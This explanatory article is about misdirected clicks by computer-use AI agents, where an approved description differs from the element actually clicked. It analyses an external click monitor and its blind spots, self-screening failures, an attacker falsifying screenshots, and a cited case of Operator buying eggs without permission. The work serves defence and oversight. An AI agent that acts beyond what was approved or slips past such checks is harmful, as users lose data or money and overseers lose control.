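Before a risky click, the software around an agent should look up which element the click will hit and show that element to the person approving the click. The agent's own description isn't enough, because an agent that misreads the screen will also describe its click wrongly. One automatic check that runs outside the agent caught 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks, but its picture comparison can't tell identical buttons apart. Undo, narrower permissions and direct commands can limit the damage from mistakes the checks miss.

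### Approving one thing and getting another

If a clerk approves deleting the duplicate of invoice 4518, the agent may still delete Osei Catering's invoice instead, because the approval request describes what the agent intends to do, while the computer acts on the coordinates of the click.

Requests that look harmless can be more dangerous. If the agent means to open an invoice but is about to click the bin icon in the same row, a prompt that reads "Open invoice 4518" gives the clerk no reason to object.

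Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat such mismatches as a security problem. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has the authority to do something and misuses it by mistake on someone else's behalf. Let D be the element the model intends to click and E(x, y) the element that is really at the coordinates it returns. The problem occurs whenever

E(x, y) ≠ D.

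The person approves a description of an action, but the computer acts at a set of screen coordinates. The two may not match if the model misjudged a position or the screen changed after the screenshot. An attacker who controls the program between the model and the computer could also cause a mismatch by altering screenshots, so a check needs a separate capture of the real display.

### What an approval prompt should show

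The prompt has to include E(x, y), and a program can often find it without any computer vision. Browsers can report which element is at a given point, and the accessibility tree gives the positions of elements in many desktop programs. A developer could build the prompt like this:

1. The program looks up the element at the proposed coordinates.
2. It finds the row or dialog that contains the element and reads the text there, since "Delete" alone doesn't identify an invoice.
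3. It adds the consequence, from a list that the developer has written for that software.
4. It shows all of this next to the agent's own description.
5. After the person approves, it looks up the element again and cancels the click if anything has changed.

For the misdirected deletion, the clerk would then get something like this:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Agent's description | Delete the duplicate of invoice 4518 |
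| Element at the click position | Delete, in the row "4602, Osei Catering, 9 March, 912.00" |
| Consequence | Erases the invoice permanently |

The clerk can now find the mistake by comparing two numbers. The row's details matter even when the click is right, because two entries in the list are numbered 4518. "Delete invoice 4518?" could refer to either, and only the date of entry shows whether the agent has chosen the later one.

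OpenAI tells developers that a confirmation should explain the action, the risk, and how the agent will apply the data or change. It doesn't ask them to show the element at the click position. However, OpenAI does publish sample code that checks the click position on a page with a single permitted control. The program reads the control's position and size from the page, refuses any click outside the control, and checks again after approval in case the page has moved.

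An invoice list needs a stricter rule, because a click can land on a Delete icon and still delete the wrong invoice. The program has to tie the clerk's approval to a specific invoice, because the list may reorder while the clerk is reading and put a different invoice's Delete icon at the approved coordinates.

Software can also do part of the comparison. If the agent has to supply the invoice number and date of entry with every deletion, the program can compare them with the text of the row, character by character, and automatically block the deletion if they don't match. The clerk then only has to decide whether the firm wants to delete that entry.

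If the agent wrongly treats entry 4581 as a duplicate of 4518, its description and click will match, so checking one against the other won't reveal the mistake. The prompt should also show the entry the agent treated as the original, so that the clerk can compare the two entries before deciding.

In a remote desktop session that supplies only a picture, the program has no element to look up, but it can still show the clerk a strip of the current screen with the click position marked. The strip should span the whole row, including the invoice number. Page data also has gaps, since an icon without a text label may be listed only as "button".

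### An automatic check on the click

Liu and colleagues built a check that runs after the agent has proposed a click and before the computer performs it. It has two parts:

- The program cuts out a picture of 100 by 100 pixels around the click and finds the most similar picture in a collection of permitted and restricted elements.
- It compares the agent's written reasoning with short descriptions of safe and dangerous actions in the same way.

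If either part finds a closer match on the restricted or dangerous side, the program blocks the click. The comparison model is small, with 120 million parameters, and takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics chip.

The researchers tested the check on 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, covering 26 professional programs. For each screenshot, they simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. The picture comparison alone caught 83.1% of the 780 wrong clicks. Letting the check also block clicks based on the agent's reasoning raised this to 87.4%. Both versions let through 88.8% of the correct clicks.

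In that test, three clicks in four were wrong, but an agent that misses 2% of its targets makes only about 20 wrong clicks in 1,000. If the check were as accurate as in the test, it would catch about 17 of them and also block about 110 correct clicks, so only about one blocked click in seven would be a real mistake. Blocking every flagged click would make the agent very slow, although a developer could limit blocking to screens where a wrong click does harm.

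The simulated mistakes were probably also easier to catch than real ones. The paper's phrase "random crops" suggests that the wrong clicks were placed at random. In the census of small models' misclicks, random clicks mostly hit the background, while most real misses hit another element.

A more basic limit is that the picture comparison doesn't use the instruction. It can detect that a click is on something that looks restricted, but not that the agent meant to click something else. Liu and colleagues also reproduced 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a safety test for computer-use agents. The check blocked all seven harmful actions, but only one was a mismatch, in which the agent meant to click "Cancel" and the click was on "Install Now". It blocked the other six because the button looked dangerous. The check also blocked two of the six safe actions, including a deletion the user had asked for.

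The researchers then tried 20 scenarios with identical grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", ten of them dangerous. The picture comparison caught none of the dangerous scenarios, while the reasoning comparison caught all ten and let the safe ones through. But the dangerous scenarios came with reasoning such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server". An agent that misclicks would instead write what it meant to do, such as deleting a duplicate.

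Both parts would miss the error in the invoice list, because the five bins look the same and the agent's reasoning is the same whichever one it clicks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't determine which file an agent has selected or whether an email is going to the right person. Reading the row from the page code works better in these cases, when the code is available.

### Developers' rules and restrictions

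OpenAI's rules for developers sort actions by how much say the user should have.

| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user has to take over | The last step of changing a password, getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent asks immediately before acting | Deleting data, sending messages, confirming payments, changing account permissions |
| Permission in the original request is enough | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files, accepting a third party's "are you sure?" warning |

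If only the model applies these rules, a misclick can bypass them. OpenAI tells developers to enforce the rules in their own application and not to treat the model's request as the user's permission. For clicks, this works only if the application knows which element is at the coordinates.

People should be especially careful about letting an agent accept "are you sure?" warnings, since such a warning may be the last safeguard after a misclick. Deletions should still require fresh confirmation from the user, but the application has to recognise that the warning is about a deletion.

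Batches of actions are another weak point. Anthropic advises developers to check for human confirmation before each action in a batch. OpenAI gives similar advice and adds that approving a script once isn't enough, because a single script can perform many actions. The functions the script calls should also check permissions.

According to Google's developer guide *Computer Use*, its system attaches a safety decision to some proposed actions, classing them as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. Gemini 3 models also return a stated intent that explains the action. This is useful for a log, but it is the agent's own description and can be wrong about where the click will land. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that businesses can choose whether to require confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions.

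Products for end users add modes with different amounts of supervision. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has a manual mode in which the agent pauses before every action and the user chooses Allow or Deny, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes the side panel's default mode, in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. Self-screening can catch a payment that the agent has identified as a payment, but it's a weak defence against misclicks because the agent may repeat the same misreading when it screens the action.

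Some restrictions don't depend on the agent's reading of the screen. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases and financial transactions in every mode, and lets an organisation's administrators limit the agent to approved sites. In OpenAI's Codex, users decide which applications the agent may operate, and can choose "Always allow" for an application they trust. But that permission applies to the whole application, so allowing an accounting program also allows the agent to click its delete buttons.

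Anthropic also recommends running the agent on a dedicated virtual machine with minimal privileges. This protects the user's other files and programs, but not the invoices, because the agent still has to log in to the firm's real accounting system to do its work. Anthropic advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision.

### How much can a person catch?

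The value of a prompt depends on whether it appears and whether the person notices the mistake. If a share a of harmful clicks trigger a prompt and people notice a share d of those mistakes, the expected number of harmful clicks falls from H to

H × (1 − a × d).

When OpenAI tested Operator in 2025, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. If it asked before the same share of harmful clicks, the prompts would prevent 92% of the harm if users caught every mistake, but only 46% if they caught half. The share of harmful misclicks that trigger a prompt would be much lower unless the application looks up the click target.

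OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides for developers don't give a value for d, which probably depends on how often prompts appear and what they show. On the illustrative figures from the earlier estimate, about one click in 6,250 would hit something irreversible by mistake. A clerk who spent four seconds approving each click would press Allow for about seven hours between such mistakes, and few people would still be reading the prompts by then.

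Prompting only before deletions means fewer prompts, and a larger share of them describe mistakes. Suppose each task includes five deletions and the agent chooses the wrong bin 2% of the time. The clerk then gets five prompts per task, and about one in 50 describes a mistake. Mistakes are still rare, but the clerk is much more likely to read the prompts properly when there are only five short ones. OpenAI suggests reducing the number further by grouping several imminent, clearly defined actions into one confirmation. Listing ten deletions together would also let the clerk compare them, although a single Approve button makes it easy to skip a row.

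A firm could measure d, the share of wrong clicks that clerks reject, before relying on it. It could add known wrong clicks to a practice session and count the rejections. Half the clerks would see only the agent's description, and the other half would also see the row that the click will hit. The firm could then repeat the test with fewer wrong clicks to see how much attention drops when mistakes become rare.

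Users can also supervise an agent by watching it live. OpenAI's booking demo lets the user watch the browser, take control, hand it back or stop the run. An observer may notice the agent filling in a strange form and stop it in time. But a misclick on a bin icon takes effect at once, so the observer can only react to the result. Live observation therefore works best alongside a confirmation step or an undo button.

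### Undo, delays and limits

Since neither people nor programs will catch every wrong click, the software should also limit what a missed one can do.

| Measure | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Undo or a recycle bin | Makes the mistake cheap to repair | Somebody has to notice it in time |
| Delayed execution | Leaves time to cancel | Achieves little if nobody checks the queue |
| Spending limit | Caps the financial loss | Allows any mistake below the limit |
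| Account without the right to delete | Makes a click on a bin harmless | Somebody else has to make the real deletions |

An agent needs to ask for confirmation less often when its actions can be undone. In the earlier cost example, the agent had to pause before a deletion whenever the chance of error was above 0.5%. If the program keeps deleted invoices in a bin and restoring one costs $2 instead of $100, the threshold rises to $0.50 / $2 = 25%, and the agent would almost never need to interrupt the clerk.

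This calculation assumes that somebody finds the mistake. A short daily list of deleted invoices would help, but an automatic comparison would be better. The program saves the list of invoices before the agent starts and compares it with the list afterwards. If the clerk asked for one deletion, only the invoice entered on 12 March should be missing. This would catch an agent that deleted Osei Catering's invoice by accident and then deleted the right one as well, because two invoices would be missing. OpenAI likewise advises developers to check the outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer.

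Emails and payments often can't be undone, so they need a delay instead. An email could wait in the outbox for ten minutes, and payments could wait until the clerk reviews them at the end of the day. The clerk then reads the recipients and amounts in one place, from the program's own records. The software that carries out the delayed action should check that the details are still valid, since a price or bank account may have changed.

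A spending limit doesn't depend on a person watching or on the agent reading the screen correctly, but it's crude. A $20 limit would have stopped Operator from buying eggs for $31.43 without permission, but a $50 limit would not have. OpenAI's original rules for Operator were stricter about stocks, barring the agent from buying or selling them at all because the company considered the risk too great even with confirmations.

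Removing permissions is similarly blunt and often more useful. The firm could give the agent an account that can mark an invoice as a possible duplicate but can't delete it. A click in the wrong row would then only mark Osei Catering's invoice, and the clerk would find the mistake when reviewing the marked entries. The clerk has to make the final deletions, which takes little time if there are few.

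### Direct commands instead of clicks

A developer can also give the agent commands to use instead of clicks. For example, the agent calls "delete entry 5" rather than clicking a bin icon, and the accounting program finds the entry by its internal number. Many such commands use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such commands help. It added 158 commands for seven common applications to OSWorld and let agents choose between a command and an ordinary mouse or keyboard action at every step. The table gives the averages of three runs on 361 tasks, with at most 50 steps per task.

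| Model | Completed, mouse and keyboard only | Completed, with commands | Average steps, without and with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 → 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 → 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 → 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 → 37.2 |

The two models that had done worst with mouse and keyboard roughly doubled their scores. In one task, the agent had to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to select the column with the mouse but succeeded with commands that create a sheet and copy data. Qwen2.5-VL gained almost nothing and needed more steps, so some models can't make good use of the extra commands.

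Claude 4 Sonnet completed 42.4% of the tasks where a command would help, and 35.3% with a command, so it used commands in about 83% of its successes. Jia and colleagues describe the use of commands as low because the best model reached only 36.3% on their measure, but that measure counts only tasks that the agent completed, so it can't exceed the success rate.

Liu and colleagues cite the same benchmark for the claim that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their target, but *OSWorld-MCP* gives no rate of missed clicks. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks with commands, so the 56.7% is almost certainly the share of tasks it failed for any reason.

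The models in the table date from 2025, and the results don't show whether commands reduce harmful mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that commands are often easier to log than clicks but can also do more at once. A badly written command could delete every invoice from Harlow Print, whereas a click on the wrong bin deletes only one. Giving a model more commands can also make it perform worse. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 commands instead of only those for the current application, its success rate with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

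Narrow commands avoid much of this risk. OpenAI's Decisions interface is for cases where the application already knows every allowed action in full. The application lists the options, the model picks one, and the application approves it and carries it out. For the invoice list, the options might be to delete the 4518 entry of 5 March, delete the one of 12 March, or ask the clerk. The agent can still choose the wrong option, but it can't delete Osei Catering's invoice.

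A command can also enforce the clerk's rule. The accounting program could refuse to delete an entry unless an earlier one has the same number, supplier and amount. It would then refuse to delete invoice 4602, which has no duplicate, and invoice 4581, which an agent might confuse with 4518. This takes a few lines of code, but someone has to foresee the task and write them. The agent's account must also lose permission to delete invoices through the ordinary screen, or a stray click on a bin icon would bypass the rule.
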